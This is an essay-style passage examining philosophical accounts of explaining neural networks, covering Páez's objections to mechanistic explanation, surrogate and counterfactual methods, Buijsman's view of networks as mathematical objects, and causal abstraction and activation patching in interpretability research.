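Páez argues against new mechanism from the premise that entities and activities are located in space and time, and that causal processes are essential to any mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network in three ways: as an architecture, as circuits, and as a single step from input to output. Páez dismisses the first two for the reasons he gave against the causal-mechanical account, and he calls the third functional.

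Páez rejects the functional description by drawing on Machamer and colleagues, who hold that a function is a role that something plays in a mechanism. For example, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood describes what it contributes to the circulatory system, so there has to be such a system. By the same reasoning, saying that a network sorts mammograms by density requires an underlying mechanism, and Páez says there isn't one.

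Páez's dismissal of the architecture needs more support than he gives it. Machamer and colleagues never require an activity to transmit a mark, and Páez himself quotes their remark that their approach is compatible with Salmon's only "in some ways". Their account excludes nodes because it requires entities to be material things, a requirement some later mechanists have dropped.

Páez writes of the functional description that there is "no genuine mechanism to speak of", which is in tension with his earlier concession that the circuits contain genuine causal processes. A run on a hospital computer also looks like a mechanism. His real objection must be that nobody can say which of the computer's parts and activities correspond to which steps in the network, and that objection depends entirely on his claim about matching.

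### Can anyone know the weights?

Páez makes his argument about access while discussing Hempel's deductive account, on which the explanation of a grade would list every weight in the network. He objects that nobody can verify such a list, because there is "no direct access to the hidden layers", the layers between input and output. If he is right, nobody can show that any detailed description of a network is true, whatever account of explanation it follows.

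He supports the claim with a passage on identifiability from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all settings of its parameters but one. Models with hidden variables often aren't identifiable, because swapping the variables gives an equivalent model. The small network isn't identifiable either. Swapping h1 and h2 leaves every output the same, and the version with doubled and halved weights also gives the same outputs. Even someone who had recorded the output for every possible input could not tell which version produced them.

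Non-identifiability limits what someone can infer about a network's weights *from data*, but the person who runs the network can read the weights in the file that the program loads. So non-identifiability doesn't support Páez's conclusion that nobody can verify which of many equivalent models generated a given output. Anyone who opens the file for the small network will find 1 and −1 where the doubled version has 2 and −2. They can also check the file against a run by recording h1 for the input (3, 1), which is 2 in the original, 4 in the doubled version and 0 in the version with the neurons exchanged.

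Researchers who study the insides of networks take this access for granted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that these researchers know a model's weights and architecture in advance, observe its activations exactly and can intervene on it at any point. They compare such researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. In their view, researchers still lack an understanding of the whole system, which knowledge of its parts does not automatically provide.

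Páez's claim does hold for some people. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's structure from "black-box access", which lets someone feed in inputs and collect outputs but not see what happens in between. A patient whose mammogram goes through a hospital's system has only black-box access, as does a customer of a company that sells the use of a network but keeps the weights secret. But keeping the weights secret does not make them impossible for humans to know.

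Páez also worries that even someone who can read every weight may not know what the weights have to do with the features of the input, because the effect of changing one input depends on the others. In the small network, for example, raising x1 by 1 takes the output from 2 to 3 if the inputs are (3, 1), but from 2 to 1 if they are (1, 3). Páez infers that no single lawlike statement can express how inputs relate to outputs. But |x1 − x2| expresses this relation for the small network, so nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out such a statement. Nobody has a formula that short for the mammogram network. This is a serious obstacle to understanding, but Erasmus and colleagues distinguish understanding from explanation, and Páez needs an argument against that distinction before he can use the obstacle as an objection to their view.

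Páez also objects to the deductive account more directly, because a list of weights is not a law. Hempel denied that a finite conjunction of statements about particular things could be a law, and Páez says that a description of a trained model is such a conjunction. Yet he also likens models to laws of nature, because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The list of weights is finite, but the function they determine extends to inputs nobody has tried. Either way, the objection does not affect the causal accounts, since neither Salmon nor the new mechanists require an explanation to contain a law.

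Without the claim about access, Páez has not shown that a true text is unavailable, because someone with the file can write down how the arithmetic led from the pixels to the grade, though it may take many pages. But he is right that a true account of the arithmetic is not yet an account of causes, as Salmon and Machamer and colleagues understand them, even if it calls the numbers "signals".

### Understanding in place of explanation

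Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" than repair it. He was already moving in this direction in 2019, when he argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to its stakeholders, and that explanatory methods lack a clear goal until someone says what understanding is.

*Axe the X in XAI* treats understanding as a kind of success. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, it holds that people understand something to the extent that they can use their knowledge of it. Someone who understands a network can say what it would do with other inputs, fix it, improve it or game it. De Regt gives the example of a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand the warming, because the student has no idea how carbon dioxide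 causes it. One attraction of this view is that others can test whether a person understands something by watching what that person can do.

Páez recommends surrogate models, which are simple models whose outputs approximate those of a complicated one. A surrogate might be a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree, in which a user answers a series of questions to reach an output. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares surrogates to the toy models of the sciences, which are also very simple and highly idealised. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations of this kind have to be wrong, since a completely faithful one would simply be the original model. This is not true in general, because |x1 − x2| matches the small network on every input and is shorter than the program. But surrogates for large networks usually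 do get some cases wrong, and Páez accepts this, calling them "true enough", a phrase he borrows from Catherine Elgin.

Experiments with users only partly support this proposal. Páez describes a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) that tested whether people could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Seeing rules made people better at identifying the decisive factor but no better at predicting the advice, which is the ability Páez's account of understanding requires. An older study he also cites, by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), is more favourable to rules.

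His main example of a surrogate, a system that Letham and colleagues built in 2015 to estimate the risk of stroke, has a different problem. Its short lists of rules perform about as well as some opaque methods trained on the same data, but they come from patient data, not from the outputs of an opaque model. A doctor who understands the rules therefore understands a good replacement for the opaque model, but may know nothing about that model itself.

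It is also unclear whether a false explanation can succeed for long. Boge and Mosig (2025) give the example of scurvy in *Put it to the Test*. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons could treat the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration for all sailors in 1797, but for more than a century afterwards the remedy sometimes failed. Boiling the juice or keeping it in copper had ruined it, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute for Mediterranean lemons. Nobody understood these failures until the discovery in 1933 that vitamin C was the active ingredient. Boge and Mosig conclude that explanations of AI systems should meet the same standards as other scientific explanations, and in particular should be testable. Páez's tests assess the user, who can pass them for years with a surrogate that gives the wrong reasons.

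Páez can reply that understanding comes in degrees and that the navy understood scurvy a little. This is reasonable, but the navy lacked a true account of what the cure depended on. Räz holds that an explanation needs some basis in fact and a form that people can grasp, and that these requirements conflict because the full history of an output is too large for anyone to take in. Räz's view keeps Páez's concern for users without giving up on truth, but it also rejects the view of Erasmus and colleagues that a text nobody can follow may still explain.

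### Why counterfactuals are more natural but still troubled

Given his objections to processes and mechanisms, Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not choose an account like Woodward's, in which an explanation shows how the output would have differed if something else had been different. Such an account does not need physical processes, which Páez thinks have no place in machine learning. Erasmus and colleagues say they did not choose one because such accounts depend heavily on the interests of whoever asks for the explanation, which conflicts with the indefeasibility thesis. Páez answers that the thesis is false for networks, so the conflict is no reason to reject these accounts.

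He nevertheless has doubts about the counterfactual methods in use. A typical one tells a rejected loan applicant that the bank's system would have said yes had their income been higher and everything else the same. Páez lists several problems with such methods:

- Small changes to the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- The methods look for the closest input that would have changed the output, but there is no principled way to decide what counts as close.
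- Few researchers check whether users benefit. Of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations in one survey, only 36 included a study with users. In the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation at all.
- The methods usually treat the inputs as causally independent, although in life they are not. Nobody can add ten years to their credit history without getting older.

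Páez considers the last problem the deepest, because a counterfactual means little without a theory or causal model that specifies what could vary and what would vary with it. He is right about advice to applicants, who need to know what they can change. But the network will return a definite output even for an input that describes a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A researcher can therefore vary each input separately to find out how the output depends on it, however closely the inputs are linked in the population. The researcher also does not have to settle which inputs count as close to the original, unless they want to single out one alternative input as *the* explanation.

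Páez's doubts therefore apply more to particular methods than to the idea that an output depends counterfactually on inputs and weights. In *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, Durán examines two attempts to fit machine learning into Woodward's framework, by Watson and Floridi (2021) and Buijsman (2022), and concludes that both make progress but fall short as accounts of scientific explanation. In his chapter for the same volume as Páez's, Buijsman agrees that the causal-mechanical account fails for networks, but he keeps counterfactual dependence and denies that it has to be causal.

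## The case for treating networks as mathematical objects

When a hospital computer grades a mammogram, its chip carries out one operation after another on the image until it produces a grade. Buijsman agrees with Erasmus and colleagues that this is a causal process. But he thinks that people who want a network explained are asking about the abstract object that the chip runs, and that an abstract object contains no causes.

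### A function and an artifact

One of Buijsman's reasons is that networks approximate mathematical functions. Several theorems show that large enough networks can approximate any function in a very wide class as closely as desired. Some tools for explaining networks also work directly on the function. For example, a method by Simonyan and colleagues (2013) uses the function's gradient to highlight the pixels where a small change in brightness would change the output most. Buijsman argues that if the aim is to understand the function, how a machine calculates it is a separate matter.

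This alone doesn't establish much. Physicists learn how pendulums behave by studying an equation that gives the period to a good approximation, but a pendulum is not a mathematical object.

His other reason is that a network is software, and many philosophers think software is abstract. Timothy Colburn called it a "concrete abstraction" in 1999. On his view, software needs both a language to describe it and hardware to execute it, yet programmers treat it as something that will run on any machine. Buijsman finds it hard to see how one thing could be both abstract and concrete. He prefers the later accounts of Turner (2011), Irmak (2012) and Duncan (2017), who regard software as an abstract artifact, which people create for a purpose but which is not identical to any copy or run. Duncan defines a program as "a specification that consists of one or more programming language instructions", with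 a concrete version that a machine can read. In Primiero's scheme, too, the algorithm is an abstract representation of a mathematical function.

Treating a network as a mathematical object captures a real difference between networks and pendulums. If a pendulum swings more slowly than the equation predicts, the equation is wrong or incomplete. But if a faulty memory cell makes a laptop running a network show 7 instead of 2, the laptop is wrong. The program sets a standard that the machine can fail to meet, so the program and the machine's behaviour can't be the same thing.

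A trained network can also make mistakes that are not failures by this standard. When the mammogram network grades a dense image as fatty, the code may have no bugs and every transistor may have worked. The grade then matches the program exactly, though it isn't what the programmers intended. Buijsman's view is most attractive in cases like this, because any working computer with the same file would have given the same wrong grade. It therefore makes sense to look for the explanation in the weights and the image and ignore the chip.

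However, an explanation can ignore the details of the hardware and still be causal. A gas would have had the same pressure if its molecules had taken different paths, but an interventionist still says that heating the gas causes the pressure to rise. Grading a patient is also an event that happens at a particular time. Buijsman needs a causal premise, that the machine worked properly, to get from the abstract network to that event.

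His two reasons also point to different abstract objects, a mathematical function and a piece of software. Unlike software, the function |x1 − x2| has no creator and can't contain a bug.

### Two networks with one function

A second network with two inputs shows why it matters which abstract object he means:

g = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 2g − (x1 − x2)

This network has one middle neuron, and its inputs also feed directly into the output. (ResNet-18 has similar shortcuts around some of its layers.) Input (3, 1) gives g = 2 and y = 4 − 2 = 2. Input (1, 3) gives g = 0 and y = 0 − (−2) = 2. The output is always |x1 − x2|, as in the first network, where y was the sum of h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1).

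The neurons h1 and g have the same activation for every input, because both are ReLU(x1 − x2), but they contribute differently to the output. If we enter (3, 1) and set the neuron to 0 while leaving all the other rules unchanged, y becomes 0 + 0 = 0 in the first network and 2 × 0 − 2 = −2 in the second, which cannot be a distance.

The function |x1 − x2| doesn't determine which of these answers is right, because it has no middle neuron whose value could be set. Describing what a neuron contributes requires a richer mathematical object, which we can call a structured computation. It consists of a list of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. The two networks compute the same function but are different structured computations.

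Buijsman allows explanations that cite a change to an artificial neuron, so he needs structured computations. His point that networks approximate functions helps him little here, because it applies equally to both networks. The argument from software is more useful, since two programs can differ even if they always give the same output.

### Interventions without causes

Buijsman holds that a network's output depends on its input and internal parts in the sense that the output could have been different if they had been different. The trained network depends on its training data in the same way. His example is face recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. Most of the faces in the training data had light skin, and more representative data greatly reduced the gap. He takes this to explain why the gap was so large. Retraining such a system is a causal process,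 but he sees it as just the easiest way to find out how the abstract network depends on its data.

He then asks how much of Woodward's four conditions for an intervention remains if we delete the word "cause". The first small network can illustrate the result. Here X is h1, Y is the output, and I is an override that is either off or set to a number that replaces the usual value of h1.

1. I must determine X. If the override is set to 0, h1 is 0.
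2. At some settings of I, X must depend on I alone. With the override at 0, h1 no longer depends on x1 or x2.
3. Any route from I to Y must pass through X. The override appears only in the rule for h1, so it can make a difference to y only through h1.
4. I must be statistically independent of anything that affects Y by another route. The other route here runs through h2. Someone who sets h1 to 0 only when h2 is large breaks this condition, and someone who ignores h2 when choosing the setting satisfies it.

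The first three conditions hold because of how the rules are written. The fourth fits mathematics less well, because a set of equations has no statistics until someone supplies a range of cases. Buijsman says only that the change must not be related to other parts of the network, so the researcher has to choose the changes properly. The condition is trivial for a single input. For example, on (3, 1), h2 is 0 however we change h1.

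Buijsman also considers a mechanistic account of mathematical explanation. In 2014 Frans and Weber adapted mechanisms to mathematical proofs by replacing activities with difference-makers, and Buijsman suggests "operations" instead for networks. But if operations are also just difference-makers, he says, little separates the mechanistic account from Woodward's.

### If the calculation had come out differently

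It is easy to say what the output would have been for a different input, because the function has a value for (1, 3) as well as for (3, 1). A change inside the calculation is more puzzling. On the input (3, 1), h1 is ReLU(3 − 1), which is necessarily 2, so it could not have been 0. On a common view of counterfactuals, anything would have been true if something impossible had been true. On this view, y would have been 0 if h1 had been 0, but it would also have been 900.

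To avoid this, Buijsman relies on *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020), which compares impossible worlds as well as possible ones. On this account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if some world where A and B are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and B is false. A world where h1 is 0 and y is 0 presumably resembles ours more than one where h1 is 0 and y is 900, because the rule for y still holds in the first.

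An earlier paper by the same philosophers, *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), describes how to reason about such cases. We decide what to hold fixed, change the fact that interests us, and work out the consequences for everything else. Holding too much fixed leads to absurd conclusions. Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 = 13 but also keeps 5 + 7 = 12 will conclude that 12 = 13, then that 0 = 1, and eventually that all numbers are equal. Baron and colleagues compare this to supposing that John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, and concluding that green would have been blue.

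Their main example is the 13-year life cycle of some North American cicadas. One explanation is that 13 is prime, so the cicadas seldom coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. To find out what would have happened if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, Baron and colleagues replace multiplication with an operation that gives 13 for 2 × 6 but otherwise matches ordinary multiplication. The cicadas would then have coincided with predators on two-year and six-year cycles, so they would not have evolved a 13-year cycle.

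Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that such a change can't be kept small. In the altered arithmetic, 2 × 6 is 13 and 6 is still 2 × 3, so 2 × 2 × 3 is 13. But 3 × 4 is still 12 and 4 is still 2 × 2, so 2 × 2 × 3 is also 12. This is a contradiction only if the grouping of the factors makes no difference, and the altered operation might lack that property. But then changing one product also removes a basic law of arithmetic, along with the theorem that no two numbers have the same prime factorisation. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* raises the related objection that such a counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers.

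This problem need not arise for networks, because we can change a neuron's value without changing arithmetic. In the second network, the two changes even have different results. If 3 − 1 had been 0, g would have been 0 and y would have been 2 × 0 − 0 = 0, because the difference x1 − x2 appears in both of that network's rules. If we instead set g to 0 and leave arithmetic alone, y is −2, and this is the result we need to work out what g contributes.

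The simplest way to find what y would be if g were 0 is to replace the rule for g with "g = 0" and work out y in the resulting network. That network is an ordinary mathematical object, so we don't need an impossible world. It is not the network we started with, but causal models treat every intervention this way. In Halpern (2025), *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, setting a variable produces a new model with the rule for that variable replaced, and his examples include whether an arsonist drops a match. An objection to replacing rules in neural networks would therefore also apply to causal models of forest fires.

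Even so, counterfactuals may not be enough for explanation. Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, grants that counterfactuals about mathematics can be informative, but argues that a theory based on them counts too many things as explanatory. A similar worry applies to large networks. If changing almost any of a million neurons would slightly alter an output, then on such a theory almost every activation is part of the output's explanation.

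### Why outputs do not explain inputs

Woodward's account needs causes partly to settle the direction of explanation. Jansson and Saatsi's *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) illustrates this with a pendulum, whose length explains its period and not the reverse. Intervening to lengthen the cord slows the swing, but no intervention on the period changes the length. Jansson and Saatsi point out that this notion of intervention becomes inapplicable or unnatural in non-causal cases. An account without causes therefore needs another basis for saying that a network's input explains its output and not the reverse.

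Several philosophers, including Jansson and Saatsi, have tried to derive the direction of explanation from indeterminacy. If the input to the small network had been (6, 1), the output would have been 5. But if the output had been 5, the input might have been (6, 1), (1, 6) or (105, 100), so no claim about which input it would have been is true.

In *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, Lange (2019) replies that counterfactual dependence can run in both directions even when explanation runs in only one. In one of his examples, someone throws a stone and breaks a window. If nobody had thrown the stone, the window would not have broken. But it also seems true that if the window had not broken, nobody would have thrown the stone, because this requires a smaller change to the world than bulletproof glass would. In another example, a mother can't divide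 23 strawberries evenly among three children. We can reason from 23 strawberries to seven each with two left over, or from that result back to the 23. The indeterminacy tends to disappear once we describe the situation in enough detail.

Buijsman accepts this criticism and adds that some explanation tools are designed to remove the indeterminacy. The counterfactual methods that Páez criticised, for example, find the nearest input that gives a desired output. With straight-line distance, the nearest input to (3, 1) that gives 5 is (4.5, −0.5). So, had the output been 5, the input would have been (4.5, −0.5). Other measures of distance may give other answers, but with any measure that picks out a single input, the input depends on the output as well as the output on the input.

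Training data raise the same difficulty. Attackers can sometimes tell from a trained network's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. This is far less than recovering the whole data set, but Buijsman expects that someone who knew the initial weights, the training procedure and the final network could recover all of it. If he is right, the network determines its training data, just as the data determine the network.

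### Language models that keep their prompts apart

Indeterminacy also disappears when a function is injective (one-to-one), meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. For example, if a network computes y = 2x + 1, an output of 7 can only come from an input of 3. Jäntgen argues in *Facing asymmetry* (2021) that a simple counterfactual theory gets the direction of explanation right when many values of the explanans correspond to one value of the explanandum, but that it makes one-to-one mathematical relations symmetrical.

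In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that one-to-one relations occur in transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, as well as in toy examples. A transformer breaks a prompt into short pieces of text, called tokens, computes a list of numbers at each one, and predicts the next token from the list at the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues show that different prompts almost surely give different lists at that position.

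Their proof begins with the distance between the lists for two different prompts. This distance is a real-analytic, and therefore very smooth, function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing on it. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different lists. They also show that training by gradient descent has no chance of moving the weights onto the thin set.

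They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and never found two prompts with the same internal state. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs a prompt exactly from the states at all its positions in one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, then does the same for the next position. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it can fail if engineers round the network's numbers to save memory.

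The indeterminacy answer provides no direction for the relation between a prompt and this internal state, because each determines the other. If nothing else gave explanation a direction, the state would explain why the prompt was a question about Paris just as well as the prompt explains the state. Jäntgen suggests accepting this symmetry for one-to-one mathematical explanations. That may be tolerable for two equivalent facts about numbers, but it is hard to accept that a model's state explains its prompt.

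A defender of the indeterminacy answer can point out that the theorem does not cover the text a model writes, and many prompts lead to the same next word. Prompts up to a given length are also finite in number, while the possible states form a continuum, so most states correspond to no prompt. It is therefore unclear what the prompt would have been if the state had been slightly different. But the direction of explanation shouldn't depend on these details. The prompt helps explain both the internal state and the next word, although only the state can be traced back to a single prompt.

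### The order of execution

Philosophers have proposed other sources for the missing direction. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, appeals to the theoretical context in which someone offers an explanation. Buijsman appeals to the order in which a machine carries out a program's instructions. The training procedure needs data before it can run, and the network needs an input before it can compute an output. Overwriting the output during a run doesn't change the input. This answer works even for injective functions, because a program that computes 2x + 1 still needs x first.

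The appeal to runs brings causation back, and Buijsman more or less says so. He is willing to rely on the asymmetry of causation in concrete implementations. He also accepts that explanations by constraint, which show that a result had to hold on mathematical grounds, need some other source of direction because they are not tied to a procedure that a machine runs. His position is consistent, since an explanation can cite mathematical facts even if its direction comes from something causal. But if the account needs causes in the machine to rule out backward explanations, it is less independent of causation than it first appears.

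Order in time is also too crude a guide to which values depend on which. A program may compute h1 before h2 even though h2 does not depend on h1, and a chip with parallel circuits may compute both at once. The direction of dependence comes from which values each rule uses. The rule for y uses h1 and h2, and the rule for h1 doesn't use y. This direction belongs to the structured computation whether or not any machine runs it. Buijsman comes close to this version, which gives him a direction without causes, when he says that execution determines one value using another and not the other way around.

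Mathematics alone doesn't determine which structured computation a given system performs. The equation y = 2x + 1 is equivalent to x = (y − 1)/2, so a program could compute either variable from the other. We say that a particular system computes y from x because somebody loaded the program that does this, and the machine takes in x and produces y. The abstract computation has its own direction, but we need facts about the machine to show that this computation, and not its reverse, is the right description of the system.

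A structured computation has rules that run in one direction and interventions that replace them, so it looks just like a causal model. Halpern applies such models to mathematics. He sees no real conceptual difference between saying that the prime number 4373 is the sum of two squares because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and saying that a child did badly at school because of a year of remote learning. Most philosophers would classify these explanations separately. Halpern grants that mathematical facts are not themselves causal, but he still treats proofs as causal explanations. He and Buijsman differ mainly over whether to use the word "causal".

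## The case that interventions are enough for causal explanation

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that knowing what a network's output would have been under interventions on its parts is enough to explain that output causally. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) start from the assumption that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they note that Gualtiero Piccinini and others deny this. They broadly follow Woodward's account, on which an explanation also shows how someone could in principle control the outcome.

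In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner define X as a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every other variable stays fixed. The definition doesn't require marks, conserved quantities or material parts, so an activation can be a cause. Millière and Buckner compare experiments on networks to biological experiments that remove a gene, stimulate a region of the brain or switch on neurons with light.

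### Reading an activation and changing it

Correlations inside a network can mislead people about causes, just as a barometer can. Researchers often train a second program, called a probe, to read some fact about the input from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses it.

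An intervention can test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023) on Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Li and colleagues used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to fit a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the activations affect the predicted moves and aren't just correlated with them.

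The most common experiment of this kind is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it normally completes with "Berlin", but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the France prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component makes a difference to which capital the model names.

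In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched a network that classifies sounds. The network gave a recording of rain a score of 0.002 for "vacuum cleaner". They then replaced the output of one module in the first block with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The score rose to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer.

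Researchers can instead set an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. An interchange has the advantage of giving the component a value it really has on some input, whereas it might never be zero in normal use.

Patching can show that a module matters without showing what it computes. Erasmus and colleagues would count a list of every multiplication in the network as an explanation, but Millière and Buckner say that such a list, on its own, does not genuinely explain the network's behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, hold a view between these two. They think we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts don't give people an understanding of how it works. They therefore look for an algorithm that is simple enough for people to follow and faithful to the network, and they use causal models to define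 "faithful".

### When a simple model is faithful to a complicated one

A causal model is a pair M = (V, F), where V is the set of variables and F contains the function for each one. The parents of a variable are the other variables that its function uses. Input variables have no parents, so their functions are constants. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can start from the inputs and work out every other value in turn. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the resulting values Run(M).

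A hard intervention replaces the functions of one or more variables with constants. Applying an intervention i to a model M gives the model Mᵢ. For example, setting h1 to 0 in the first small network is a hard intervention.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. To compare them, we need a map τ that translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

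τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the detailed model L, run it and translate the result, we must get the same values as if we had translated the intervention first and run the simple model H with it. The maps can leave some settings and interventions of L untranslated, but they must cover all those of H.

H is a constructive abstraction of L if grouping variables of L yields maps τ and ω that form an exact transformation. Each variable X in H corresponds to a group Π_X of variables in L, and a function π_X maps the group's values to a value of X. The groups do not overlap. Some variables of L may belong to no group, and H leaves these out.

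An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constants from another run. It needs a base input b, a source input s and a set of variables X to change:

X ← the value of X in Run(Mₛ),

where Mₛ is the model with its inputs set to s. The model then runs on b with X held at that value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions for which L and H give the same output after translation. At 100%, H abstracts L exactly, and at lower values it does so approximately. Millière and Buckner think that approximate abstraction is the realistic aim for large language models.

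### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate these definitions with a network that takes two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1. Its task is to classify whether the pairs match, meaning that the two values are equal in both pairs or different in both. The input (1, 1, 0, 0) is a match because the values are equal in both pairs, and (1, 0, 0, 1) is a match because they differ in both. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) is not a match because the values differ only in the first pair.

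A simple circuit can do this in two steps. B1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for the other two. The output C is 1, meaning "match", if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

The network looks quite different:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

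y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4)

An output of 0 means "match", and anything above 0 means "no match". The first layer contains two copies of the middle layer that computes |x1 − x2|. The sum h1 + h2 is therefore 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it is different, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. Everything later in the network depends only on these two sums, so there are four cases:

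| First pair | Second pair | k1 + k2 | k3 + k4 | Network's y | Circuit's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, ReLU turns −1.98 into 0.

To show that the circuit abstracts the network, we let h1 and h2 together stand for B1, which is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal. In the same way, h3 and h4 together stand for B2. C is 1 when y is 0. The four k neurons have no counterpart in the circuit.

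When the base input is (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 is 1 and h2, h3 and h4 are 0, so y is 0.01 and the network outputs "no match". The circuit gives the same answer, since B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. If we set h1 and h2 to the values they have when the first pair is (0, 0), both become 0, and so does y. The network then outputs "match", although its inputs are still (1, 0, 0, 0). In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets B1 to 1, which makes B1 equal to B2 and C equal to 1. The table also covers every other interchange on these groups, because any interchange moves the network from one row to another.

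Such tests can distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input. Another circuit might compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, and then check whether the two results agree. It also gives the right answer for all 16 input combinations, because the answer depends only on whether the number of 1s is even. If h1 and h2 stood for this circuit's first comparison, an interchange with base (1, 0, 0, 0) and source (0, 0, 1, 0) would leave the answer at "no match", because the first and third source inputs differ. In the network, the interchange instead sets h1 and h2 to 0 and changes the answer to "match".

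Whether the circuit agrees with the network also depends on which interventions we allow. No input makes h1 and h2 both 1. If we force them to be 1 while x3 and x4 are 0, then k1 and k3 are both 2 and y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no match". But h1 equals h2, so the rule for B1 gives 1 and the circuit's answer is "match". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this failure by restricting constructive abstraction to interventions that use values the network can reach on some input. An explanation can be causal even if it holds only for some interventions, but anyone who uses the circuit to explain the network should say that it fails for others.

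### A network that learned the task

The weights of the four-input network were chosen to fit the circuit. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for the same algorithm in a network that had learned its weights. They trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples of a harder version of the task, in which each of the four objects is a random list of numbers instead of a 0 or a 1. The trained network answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in its training data.

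They then had to find which part of the network corresponds to "the first pair is the same". It may not be any group of neurons, because each neuron can carry a mixture of several variables. They explain the problem with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The network's answer is "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above 0. The inputs (0, 1) give h1 = −0.34, h2 = 0.94 and a total of −1.2, which means "false". To test whether h1 stands for the first input, we replace it with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If h1 does stand for the first input, the answer should change to "true", but the total is −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

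The test fails because h1 and h2 are the coordinates of the point (x1, x2) after a 20-degree rotation. If we rotate the activations back, we recover x1 and x2. We can then change the first value from 0 to 1 and rotate again, which gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The total is then 0.08, and the answer is "true", which is correct.

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation that maximises interchange intervention accuracy while the network's weights stay fixed. In a layer of 16 neurons, the best rotation gave an accuracy of 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both relations, where guessing would give about 0.50. A search through groups of unrotated neurons reached only 0.60, and the grouping of neurons closest to the learned rotation gave 0.73.

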